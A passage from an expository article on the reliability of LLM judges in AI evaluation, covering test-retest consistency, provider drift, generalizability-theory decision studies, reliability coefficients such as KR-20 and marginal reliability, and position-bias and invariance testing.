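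In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature to zero reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining minority verdicts to the provider's system. But the experiment also varied which answer came first, so some verdicts may have changed because of the order, and the figures probably overstate pure test-retest error.

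Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices, is another common precaution. It can make a test-retest study uninformative because the judge repeats the same random draw each time. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". They varied only the seed, 100 times, and measured how well three judges agreed with one another. Agreement ranged from 0.167 to 1.00. A study that used one seed would have reported only one value from that range.

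### Zhu and Zhang's audit

Zhu and Zhang originally wanted to know whether a language model could judge, from part of a worked solution, whether the final answer would be correct. They preregistered the project, fixing their methods and pass marks in writing before collecting the data, and required the judge to pass repeatability tests before they would use it. The judge never passed in two campaigns totalling 52,988 attempted requests.

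In the first campaign, one model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, the judge, estimated the probability that each solution was correct after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of these measurements in the same session. The probabilities changed by a median of only 0.007, within the permitted 0.03, but the ranking of the four solutions was far less stable. Rank correlation between runs is 1 when the order is identical and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Its median was 0.400, against a required 0.90, and 29 of the 31 usable groups fell below that threshold.

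The rankings changed even though the probabilities were stable, because many solutions were nearly tied. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong. The median gap between the two closest probabilities in a group was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a change of 0.007 was more than enough to reorder them.

For the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang had the judge rank ten solutions at a time. At least 24 hours later, they sent 100 byte-for-byte identical requests again. They required the same complete ranking in 99 cases and got it in 78, although every request had gone through, every reply was valid, and the model information returned by the provider had not changed. The replay, which cost about 0.30 yuan, ended the campaign.

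Zhu and Zhang first called the problem "overnight drift", but dropped that explanation after testing it. They sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days, with at least two hours between runs. Two runs on the same day gave the same complete ranking in a median of 80.5% of cases, and two runs on different days in 80.0%. When they repeated the test over five more days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. The 24-hour wait had therefore contributed almost nothing to the failure to reproduce rankings. Daily medians ranged from 78% to 82.5%, but nothing they recorded would have identified the worst day in advance.

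The problem also occurred across providers. The median same-day agreement was 88% for a DeepSeek model, 85% for one from OpenAI, 78% for one from Alibaba's Qwen family and 74% for one from Mistral. These figures measure consistency and do not show which model judges best.

Some providers return a "system fingerprint", a code intended to help users notice changes in the service. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions that OpenAI supplies one and warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, the code did not help predict whether replies would agree. Mistral and Qwen returned no code. OpenAI's code took 19 different values in one day, and replies with matching codes agreed slightly less often than replies with different ones. DeepSeek's rankings changed while its code stayed the same.

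Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight judge on their own server, using batch-invariant software. When the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of the rankings repeated. With eight other streams of requests running alongside, 89.3% did. These figures exclude malformed replies; counting those as disagreements, as the original rule required, gives 92.8% and 83.0%. A tester who measures repeatability on an idle server may therefore get a much better result than the judge will achieve in use.

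From these results, Zhu and Zhang derived three levels for describing how well a study has identified its judge:

| Level | What the tester has fixed | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's name | How the service behaved during the test |
| L1 | A specific version that the provider has pinned | The model's weights stayed the same, though its outputs may still vary |
| L2 | The tester's own copy of the weights, with batch-invariant software and known hardware | Much better repeatability on a quiet server, which the tester must confirm under normal load |

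Careful users are most likely to feel safe at L1. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Zhu and Zhang cite, a fixed model identifier keeps the weights constant, but changes to the surrounding system can cause small differences in behaviour.

The near-tied solutions limit how far the results apply. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task design produced the ties, and that a judge comparing clearly different answers may be much more stable. When they planted errors in solutions, the judge placed the correct solution above a flawed one 76% to 99% of the time, depending on the group of errors, so it was not ranking at random. All the tasks were arithmetic problems in one language, and the evidence for the explanation based on ties comes from one judge. The test on their own server used one model and one pattern of load. It shows that heavy traffic can produce as much instability as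 they saw at commercial providers, but not that traffic caused it there. They also disclose that they settled part of the second campaign's protocol after seeing two early results, though they had set the 99% requirement before the replay.

Both pass marks were partly guesses, because Zhu and Zhang had not first measured what any judge could achieve. The judges did not meet the chosen standard, but a judge with 80% agreement on complete rankings may still be useful for some purposes.

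### What the task and the form of the verdict contribute

Norman and colleagues found high test-retest reliability when 16 judges graded the same items three to five times at temperature zero. The average was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Qwen 3 8B had one of the highest scores, 0.992, but it also had the strongest bias towards answers in a particular position.

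Haldar and Hockenmaier found much lower agreement between runs on MT-Bench. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and can handle more than two runs. Over three runs, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the items.

The two studies used different models and different settings. Haldar and Hockenmaier let their judges sample at random, while Norman and colleagues set the temperature to zero and suppressed the written reasoning of models that normally produce it. Norman and colleagues warn that their results may not hold with reasoning switched on. Anyone choosing a judge based on a published reliability figure should therefore check that the study used the settings they plan to use.

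Turning off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero did not make Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges more accurate. On SummaC, a test of whether summaries are faithful to their sources, Qwen3's accuracy was 79.2% without sampling and averaged 79.4% with it. The other two judges also did slightly worse without sampling. A judge at temperature zero may repeat a wrong verdict that it would reach only some of the time with sampling.

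How often a verdict changes also depends on how different the answers are. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, and the judges gave them average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The changes were concentrated in a minority of questions. Each judge had a minority-verdict rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, while the median rates were only 4% and 6%. When 20% of verdicts go against the majority, two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

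*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested a judge on 30 answers from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical standard deviation of repeated scores from 0.07 to 1.01. The correlation between the judge's average scores and the true levels still stayed at about 0.88, because the levels were far enough apart that the added variation did not change their order.

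Temperature doesn't have the same effect in every task. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), language models assessed the quality of written requirements. Their results varied substantially between runs even at temperatures of 0 and 0.3, and the variation did not consistently rise or fall with temperature.

The form of the verdict, or readout, can change the apparent size of the problem without any change in the judge. Zhu and Zhang scored their 100 next-day replays in three ways:

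- The complete ranking of ten solutions was the same in 78% of cases.
- The top-ranked solution was the same in 95%.
- The order of any two solutions was the same in 98.6%.

A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and reversing the order of any one pair prevents an exact match. In 11 of the 22 rankings that changed, the only difference was that two neighbouring solutions had swapped places. If a company uses the judge only to pick the best answer, the relevant figure is 95%. The company has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise it can pick whichever of the three supports the conclusion it wants.

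A small shift near the boundary can completely reverse a safe-or-unsafe verdict, whereas a numerical score changes only slightly. Researchers usually summarize the repeatability of numerical scores with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spacecraft-routing problem five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for a single grading, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.87 because there were only 20 solutions. It was 0.937 for the average of all five gradings, a figure that applies only to people who also average five gradings.

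Yagubyan's judges had intraclass correlations of only 0.58 and 0.77, partly because nearly all the answers were excellent and so differed little in quality. Their typical error was about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale.

### When the judge's version changes

Replacing the judge with a newer or larger model changes the measuring instrument, even if the instruction and the answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four sets of human-labelled items, testing whether accuracy changed with each step up in size or release. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next produced a reliable improvement, and only on two of the four sets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax releases differed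 significantly from its predecessor.

The MiniMax releases may still not be interchangeable. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether either version is right on significantly more of them. If 30 verdicts change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the test detects no difference, although 60 verdicts have changed. Someone who needs to keep a long series of scores comparable should therefore report the changed verdicts as well as the change in accuracy.

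The same test can detect a shift in strictness. Suppose the company upgrades its judge and regrades its 500 saved answers. Twelve answers change from safe to unsafe and two change the other way, so the score falls by two points. If neither version were stricter, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. The new judge is probably stricter, so the company should not interpret a two-point drop in its next release's score as a decline in safety.

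Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade Brazilian and American student essays and compared an older model with its successor in five cases. The average mark changed in all five, by up to 133 points on the Brazilian examination's 1,000-point scale. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have recorded a steep drop in marks even if both groups wrote equally well. Correlations with human marks did not reveal such differences in strictness. They were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, although the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points on average.

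Sunkavalli used a single hosting platform, and each comparison included both a new model and any changes to the software that ran it, so the study can't separate the two causes. This doesn't matter for detecting a change. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to reveal four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100 essays.

The comparison requires either access to both versions or saved verdicts from the old one. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, after it had graded the Brazilian essays but before it could grade the American ones.

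## Finding which part of the benchmark the error comes from

Regrading the same answers with the same judge measures only the judge's inconsistency. The company also needs to know how much error comes from its choice of judge, the wording of the instruction and the particular requests in the benchmark, because each source has a different remedy. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates these sources by extending the equation X = T + E. It splits the variance of E into components, one for each source of error that the tester has varied.

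### Separating the components

The experiment resembles the factory's gauge study. Several judges grade every saved answer under several wordings of the instruction and repeat each grading a few times. In a test of the judge, an item is a request together with the chatbot's answer.

Suppose judge A scores three answers 5, 4 and 3. If judge B scores them 4, 3 and 2, B is one point stricter on every answer, but both judges rank the answers the same way. Statisticians call this a main effect of the judge. If B instead scores them 3, 4 and 5, the averages match but the judges disagree about which answers are good, which is an interaction between item and judge. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that with only one grading per combination of item and judge, a lasting disagreement about an answer looks the same as a chance fluctuation. The tester has to repeat each grading to tell them apart.

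The variance component for a main effect, such as the judge, is the variance of the averages minus the part due to noise. Suppose three judges each grade the same 100 answers, and their average scores have a variance of 0.05. If the leftover variation in single gradings, after removing each answer's and each judge's average, has a variance of 1.0, noise adds 1.0 ÷ 100 = 0.01 to the variance of the averages. The judge component is the remaining 0.04. Statistical software estimates all the components together and can handle missing verdicts.

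*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the method on simulated data, so the right answer is known. In the simulation, three LLM judges rate 120 short requests by learners of English, using four wordings of one rubric and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between responses that all judges and wordings share | 67.5% |
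| Judges rank the responses differently | 9.5% |
| Variation between runs, and anything unexplained | 6.7% |
| Some judges are stricter overall | 4.8% |
| Particular pairings of judge and wording rank the responses differently | 4.5% |
| Some wordings produce stricter scores overall | 3.3% |
| Wordings rank the responses differently | 3.2% |
| A wording's strictness depends on the judge | 0.5% |

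For a single judge and wording, agreement between runs was typically 0.93, which most researchers would consider excellent. The generalizability coefficient, the reliability ratio counting every source of reordering as error, was only 0.74. Agreement between runs is higher because a judge's peculiar opinion of an answer recurs in every run and looks like a real property of the answer. If the actual scores matter as well as the ranking, differences in strictness also count as error, and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

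### Planning the next evaluation

With estimates of the components, a tester can predict the error of a design before paying for it. This step is called a decision study. For the average score of one chatbot over N items, V wordings, M judges and R repetitions, the formula is:

variance of the average = items/N + wordings/V + judges/M + (items × wordings)/(N·V) + (items × judges)/(N·M) + (wordings × judges)/(V·M) + residual/(N·V·M·R)

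Each name stands for a variance component, and "×" marks an interaction. The standard error is the square root of the total. The judge component is not divided by the number of items, N, so adding items cannot reduce its contribution.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, provide real figures for a worked case. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and the same five models graded all the answers from 1 to 10. For the answers from GPT-5.2, the variance components were 0.634 for questions, 0.076 for fresh answers to the same question, 0.339 for judges and 0.564 for everything else. The judges all used one wording, so there is no wording component. With one answer to each question and one judge chosen from the five,

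variance = (0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564)/80 + 0.339 = 0.016 + 0.339 = 0.355,

and the standard error is 0.60 points. Other designs give these results:

| Design | Gradings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 questions, one judge | 80 | 0.60 |
| 800 questions, one judge | 800 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited questions, one judge | Unlimited | 0.58 |
| 80 questions, all five judges on each | 400 | 0.10 |
| 80 questions, the five judges taking turns | 80 | 0.13 |

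Using ten times as many questions barely reduces the error. Dividing the original 80 questions among the five judges requires no more gradings than using one judge and removes most of the error, because the lenient and strict judges balance out. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues recommend this rotation. The ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for differences between judges. GPT-5.2 scored 9.71 ± 0.11 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and 7.91 ± 0.16 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

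The bias did not cancel out when models were compared, because the judges were not equally lenient to every model. The Qwen judge's scores for the five models ranged from 7.87 to 8.02, while the GPT-5.2 judge's ranged from 6.09 to 8.67. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Zhu and colleagues also repeatedly drew subsets of their data, allowing five gradings per question. With a single judge, the top model differed from the full panel's 51% of the time. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20%.

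The company faces the same limit with its 500 requests. Its sampling error was just under 0.9 of a percentage point. If equally reasonable judges would report percentages with a standard deviation of 1 point, the combined standard error is 1.33 points. With 5,000 requests, the combined error would still be 1.04 points.

All the standard errors in the table measure distance from the average of the five judges, which may be wrong. Kishore planted such an error in the simulated data by making all three judges favour longer responses. Their scores rose by 0.23 points, relative to human scores, for each standard deviation of extra length. The analysis counted this shared preference as real differences between the responses, which made the judges look more reliable. Kishore found the preference only by comparing the judges' scores with human scores. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026)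 points out that variance components describe how much verdicts vary, while accuracy also depends on whether they lean toward the correct answer.

### Messing's measurements

Messing applied the method to the safety benchmark AILuminate. Messing sent 36 hazardous requests, three in each of 12 categories, to four models and dropped three refusals, which left 141 answers. Three judges graded each answer eight times under every combination of five wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 gradings cost about $12.

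The interaction between item and judge was the largest component, at 43.9% of the variance. The judges largely agreed on the overall percentage of safe answers but disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%, so perfecting the instruction would have reduced the variance very little.

Messing's decision study started from the usual design of one wording, one judge and no repetition. Using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the usual design and cut the error by only another 3%. Grading fewer items with more judges could still reduce the error by 9% at no extra cost.

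Adding items reduced the variance much more here than on MT-Bench, and doubling their number cut it by 38.7%. Averaging over many answers partly cancels a judge's disagreements about particular answers, but not its general leniency. Messing also treats the judges as fixed, so the formulas leave out differences in their average leniency, which Messing recommends reporting separately. If a safety percentage is meant to hold for other judges, its error estimate has to include those differences.

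The 43.9% figure depends on the method of analysis and the choice of judges. Messing calculated it by treating the safe-or-unsafe verdicts as ordinary numbers. An analysis on the log-odds scale, which statisticians often prefer for yes-or-no data, gave 87%. In a separate check, the share was 60.6% with three leading commercial models as judges and 28.3% with three open-weight ones. Judges disagreed about individual answers in all of these analyses, but the percentage applies only to this set of answers and judges.

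The advice was different for MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no LLM judge. Messing simulated several ways of using the same number of calls on a pool of 200 questions. Asking each question three times wasted two-thirds of the calls. The best plan was to use every available question first, then use the remaining calls for new wordings, which halved the typical error of the estimated accuracy compared with using one wording.

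Questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance in single results and wording for only 0.5%, but wording adds more error to the average score. Averaging over 200 questions divides the question component by 200, leaving 0.22, while using a single wording leaves the full 0.5. To decide what to fix, the tester therefore has to divide each component by the number of questions or wordings in the design before comparing them.

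Averaging over configurations can also make verdicts more accurate. Messing compared LLM judges with the majority view of nine people on 50 answers about political institutions. A single configuration (one judge, wording and temperature) agreed with the majority 76.3% of the time on average. Combining judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%, which was higher than 73% of the single configurations achieved. The answers on which configurations disagreed most were the most likely to receive a wrong verdict, so a team could send those to human graders.

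Unmeasured error also lets developers inflate their scores. A developer can evaluate a model under ten configurations and publish only the best result. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the model is the same every time. In a simulation based on political-ideology ratings, Messing found that picking the best result added 0.26 points on a five-point scale. With the safety data, the gain was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

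In the ideology simulation, averaging over eight wordings with one judge reduced the gain by 12%, using three judges with one wording reduced it by 30%, and using three judges with five wordings reduced it by 46%. These figures are for a developer who can choose the judge. If the benchmark's organizers choose the judge and keep it secret, the developer has less to exploit.

Testers can use the method with far fewer than 50,000 gradings. Messing suggests a pilot with 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions, or 450 calls, with a second judge on some of the items. The results will be rough when there are few judges or wordings. For example, Kishore's estimate of the differences in strictness between three judges was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Extra wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Suitable judges are harder to find, so a tester may have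 to limit the conclusion to the judges used.

### What counts as error depends on the claim

Limiting the conclusion to specific judges changes the reliability coefficient. If Kishore's three judges are the only ones anyone will use, the benchmark is measuring their shared opinion, and their disagreements with other possible judges don't matter. For a design with four wordings, three judges and one run, the coefficient then rises from 0.93 to 0.98. Both figures are correct, but 0.98 applies only to this panel's verdict, and 0.93 is the figure for how well that verdict would hold with similar judges.

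The same choice arises with the questions. The full NIST guidance whose summary came up earlier, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions.

Suppose a model scores 80% on each of two 100-question tests. On the first, it always answers the same 80 questions correctly and always fails the other 20. On the second, it has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. Asking every question ten times gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

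| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same 80 questions always correct | 0 | 4.0 |
| Every question correct 80% of the time | 1.3 | 1.3 |

On the first test, repeated attempts add no information, so only more questions would improve the estimate of generalized accuracy. On the second, repeated attempts improve the estimate as much as new questions do. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the arguments, but their success varied more between questions.

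The usual standard-error formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but the interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because the formula counts differences between questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. Keller and colleagues also tested a regression method on 22 models and three benchmarks that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required extra assumptions about the data. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and a company choosing between such models for public use should treat them as tied.

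For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the choice of scaffold matters most. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems (a model with its scaffold), but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves, because some models did well only with particular scaffolds.

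Hardy and colleagues prove that there is a ceiling on what extra tasks can achieve. With unlimited tasks,

reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + model-by-scaffold variance ÷ number of scaffolds).

Adding unlimited tasks to any one of these benchmarks would have raised its reliability by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. In contrast, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had data for only two scaffolds, but under the formula there is a ceiling on the reliability that more tasks can achieve, whatever the estimates are.

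### A coefficient that describes the answers

So far, the tester has measured a source of error by varying it. Some popular reliability statistics need only one round of verdicts from one judge, and they appeal to teams without reference labels. Zhu, whose judge graded short science answers against ten-point checklists, argues that these statistics cannot isolate the judge's contribution to the error.

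KR-20, named after the psychologists Kuder and Richardson, measures whether the yes-or-no parts of a test tend to rank people in the same order. For a checklist of K points,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) over the points ÷ variance of the total scores),

where p is the share of answers credited with a given point. If having one point makes an answer no likelier to have another, the variance of the totals equals the sum, and KR-20 is zero. It rises when some answers have many points and others have few.

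In Zhu's experiment, each point was present in about 55% of the answers on average, so the variances of the ten points sum to about 2.47. The correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, which is a variance of 4.67. These figures give a KR-20 of 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52, and the calculation uses none of the judge's labels. The experiment's KR-20 values were 0.5231 for the error-free labels and 0.5223 for the judge.

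The close match was partly luck. If the judge had made the same number of mistakes at random, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47. But the mistakes clustered, giving some answers several undeserved points. This spread the totals out more than random mistakes would have, so KR-20 was 0.52. A judge can therefore have a higher KR-20 because its errors are more systematic.

In Zhu's simulations with a constant error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01, when every answer had the same chance of containing each point, to 0.68, when the chances varied most. A judge that made errors on 10% of the points got 0.451 with one set of answers, and a judge that made errors on 20% got 0.457 with a more varied set, so the coefficient did not show which judge was better.

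Zhu proposes that teams with reference labels for at least some answers calculate the same statistic on those labels. This gives the score a perfect judge would get, which can be surprisingly low. With a pass mark of five points, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched the labels for 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index, a statistic from generalizability theory that looks like an accuracy, was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the error-free labels. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which testing companies use for examinations, was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the labels. It estimates whether an answer would deserve to pass on the wider range of points from which the checklist was drawn, so even perfect marking of its ten points leaves some doubt.

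These statistics are useful for other questions. Zhu matches each question to a suitable statistic, as follows:

| Question | Statistic | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy against reference labels | Reference labels |
| Where does the judge err, and in which direction? | Rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected points, for each line of the checklist | Reference labels |
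| Do the judge's decisions depend on the wording of its instruction? | Variance component for wording | Several wordings |
| Do the checklist points rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | Verdicts only |
| Would a pass survive a different choice of checklist points? | Livingston–Lewis accuracy and consistency | Verdicts only |

A team can use the error rates to identify which checklist lines to rewrite, which it can't do with KR-20. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

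### The dispute over a reliability of 0.7

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from a reliability coefficient. They had seven judges rate texts and images under an original instruction and three versions lightly edited with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They fitted a graded response model, which assumes that each text or image has a hidden quality and estimates the threshold that quality must reach for the judge to give each score. The model allows the thresholds to differ between wordings of the instruction but keeps the quality of each text or image the same.

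From this model they calculate marginal reliability:

marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality ÷ (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates).

They treat 0.7 as the minimum and write that a judge with a low value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that a judge's value, like KR-20, depends on how much the answers differ in quality, because the numerator shrinks when the answers are about equally good.

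Some of Choi and colleagues' results support this objection. When the judges assessed whether lines of dialogue were understandable, all seven scored between 0.34 and 0.53. The judges may all have been incapable of the task, but the same pattern would appear if nearly all the lines were understandable. On the naturalness of the dialogues, GPT-4o scored 0.57 with a three-point scale and 0.95 with a five-point scale, and a change of scale would not remove a fundamental lack of capability.

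Judges can have high marginal reliability even when their scores don't track human ratings. The judges' marginal reliability was highest for images, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their image scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

However, Choi and colleagues avoid the main weakness of KR-20 by varying the wording. They separately report how much each judge's use of the scale changes between wordings, which is a property of the judge. They also gave every judge the same answers, so differences in the answers can't explain why GPT-4o had a marginal reliability of 0.84 on the helpfulness of chatbot replies and GPT-4o-mini had 0.67. The comparison is evidence about consistency, but as Zhu's clustered errors show, the more consistent judge may not be the more accurate one. The method also identifies combinations of judge, scale and answers that cannot separate good answers from bad,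 which is useful even when the cause is unknown.

Zhu's evidence is also limited, because it comes from one judge and artificial answers, and Zhu did not reanalyse Choi and colleagues' data. But the objection to a universal minimum of 0.7 follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on that experiment. A team can use marginal reliability to compare judges on the same answers and the same scale. To reject a judge outright, it needs reference labels or evidence that the judge's verdicts change with the wording.

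To measure error from the wording of the judge's instruction, Zhu outlines a study in which one judge grades 210 answers under three paraphrases of that instruction. The design works even for a judge that always gives the same verdict when an instruction is repeated. Such a judge would have a perfect test-retest result, but in Zhu's simulation its dependability across wordings averaged only 0.865. Three wordings were too few for a precise estimate, since 90% of the simulated studies gave values between 0.667 and 0.988.

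## Changes that should leave the score alone

A judge can give the same verdict on every repeat and still favour whichever answer comes first, or mark an answer down because it contains blank lines. Regrading unchanged answers can't reveal such preferences, but an invariance test can. The tester changes one feature that should not matter and checks whether the score stays the same. The tester can change what the evaluator reads, such as the answers or the grading instruction, or what the tested model reads, such as the benchmark's questions.

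### Measuring the effect of a harmless change

Suppose the company removes the headings and bullet points from its 500 saved answers, has the judge grade them again, and 35 verdicts change. If an exact repeat would have changed 20 verdicts anyway, the new layout accounts for about 15 of the 35. The direction of the changes matters too. If 30 answers go from safe to unsafe and five go the other way, the score falls from 96% to 91%. A chatbot that wrote in plain paragraphs would then fail the release rule, even though its answers were just as safe.

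The company can draw this conclusion only if the edit did not change the quality of the answers. Swapping the order of two answers certainly doesn't, but other edits need checking, and whether they are harmless can depend on what the benchmark measures. Changing the indentation is cosmetic in an essay but can change what a Python program does. Paraphrasing a correct answer should not affect its score for factual accuracy, but the new version may deserve a different score for style. A longer version may add an explanation that the rubric rewards.

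*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to altered questions, counts an edit as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words) and found only five that failed this standard. Breaking up a phrase such as "greater than" could change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" could make the relation between two quantities ambiguous. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

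That criterion works for questions with an answer key. For essays or chatbot replies, a stricter check is to have experts grade the original and edited versions in random order, without knowing which is which. If the experts' average grades differ, the judge's grades should differ too, and the edit is unsuitable for an invariance test.

### Swapping the order of two answers

A tester can show a judge each pair of answers in both orders, and a judge that ignores position will choose the same answer both times. Norman and colleagues ran this test on 21 judges from nine providers, in a study of about 541,000 judgments. They report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. They also report position bias, which they define as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the answer in position A, counting both orders.

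On MT-Bench, the judges' position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

A test-retest study misses position bias because it keeps the answers in the same order. A judge that always picks the first answer, without reading either one, will give the same verdict on every repeat, so its test-retest reliability will be perfect. Swapping the answers will reverse its verdict on every pair.

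Suppose a company has a judge compare a new chatbot's answers with an old one's, and always shows the new one's answer first. The two chatbots are equally good, but on 20% of pairs the judge picks whichever answer comes first. It splits the other 80% evenly. The new chatbot wins 40% + 20% = 60% of the comparisons, and it will win about 60% however often the company repeats the test. If the company also runs the pairs in reverse order, the new chatbot wins 40% of those, and the average is the correct 50%. The average doesn't show which answer is better in the pairs where the verdict flipped, so the company should count those as ties.

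Position had more influence when the judges found the comparison harder. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. A team therefore needs to measure flips on its own material.

The flip rate is easier to interpret than the published bias figures. Qwen's flip rate on MT-Bench was 18.9%, almost equal to its bias of 0.192. But if every verdict is A or B, flips on 18.9% of pairs can move the share of A verdicts at most 9.5 percentage points away from 50%. The bias figures may be on a doubled scale, or "tie" verdicts may have affected them.

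#### Raw agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute this gap, which was at least 34 points for every judge, to chance agreement.

Correcting for chance can't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa. If the three possible verdicts (A, B and tie) are equally common, two random judges agree a third of the time, so raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, but kappa appears to include them, so the two statistics probably describe different sets of pairs. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points, and chance correction alone would produce about 9. Kappa is still the better headline figure, but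 a report should calculate it on the same items as the raw agreement.

#### A five-step validation protocol

From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a minimum set of checks for anyone about to use an LLM judge:

1. Report kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha, beside any raw agreement figure, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Grade the same items at least three times at temperature zero, with response caching switched off.
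4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on objectively correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol includes the fourth step because a judge's rank can change sharply between benchmarks. Of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. The protocol has no step for rewording the judge's instruction. Norman and colleagues used one template throughout and acknowledge that a different rubric could change the biases they measured.

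### Layout, length and paraphrase

An answer's position matters only when a judge compares answers, but a judge that grades one answer at a time can still react to how it is presented. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from the research organization RAND that automates tests for this. Dev and colleagues argue that evaluators need more reliable graders rather than more complex ones, because a simple grader with a rubric has matched elaborate methods in several fields.

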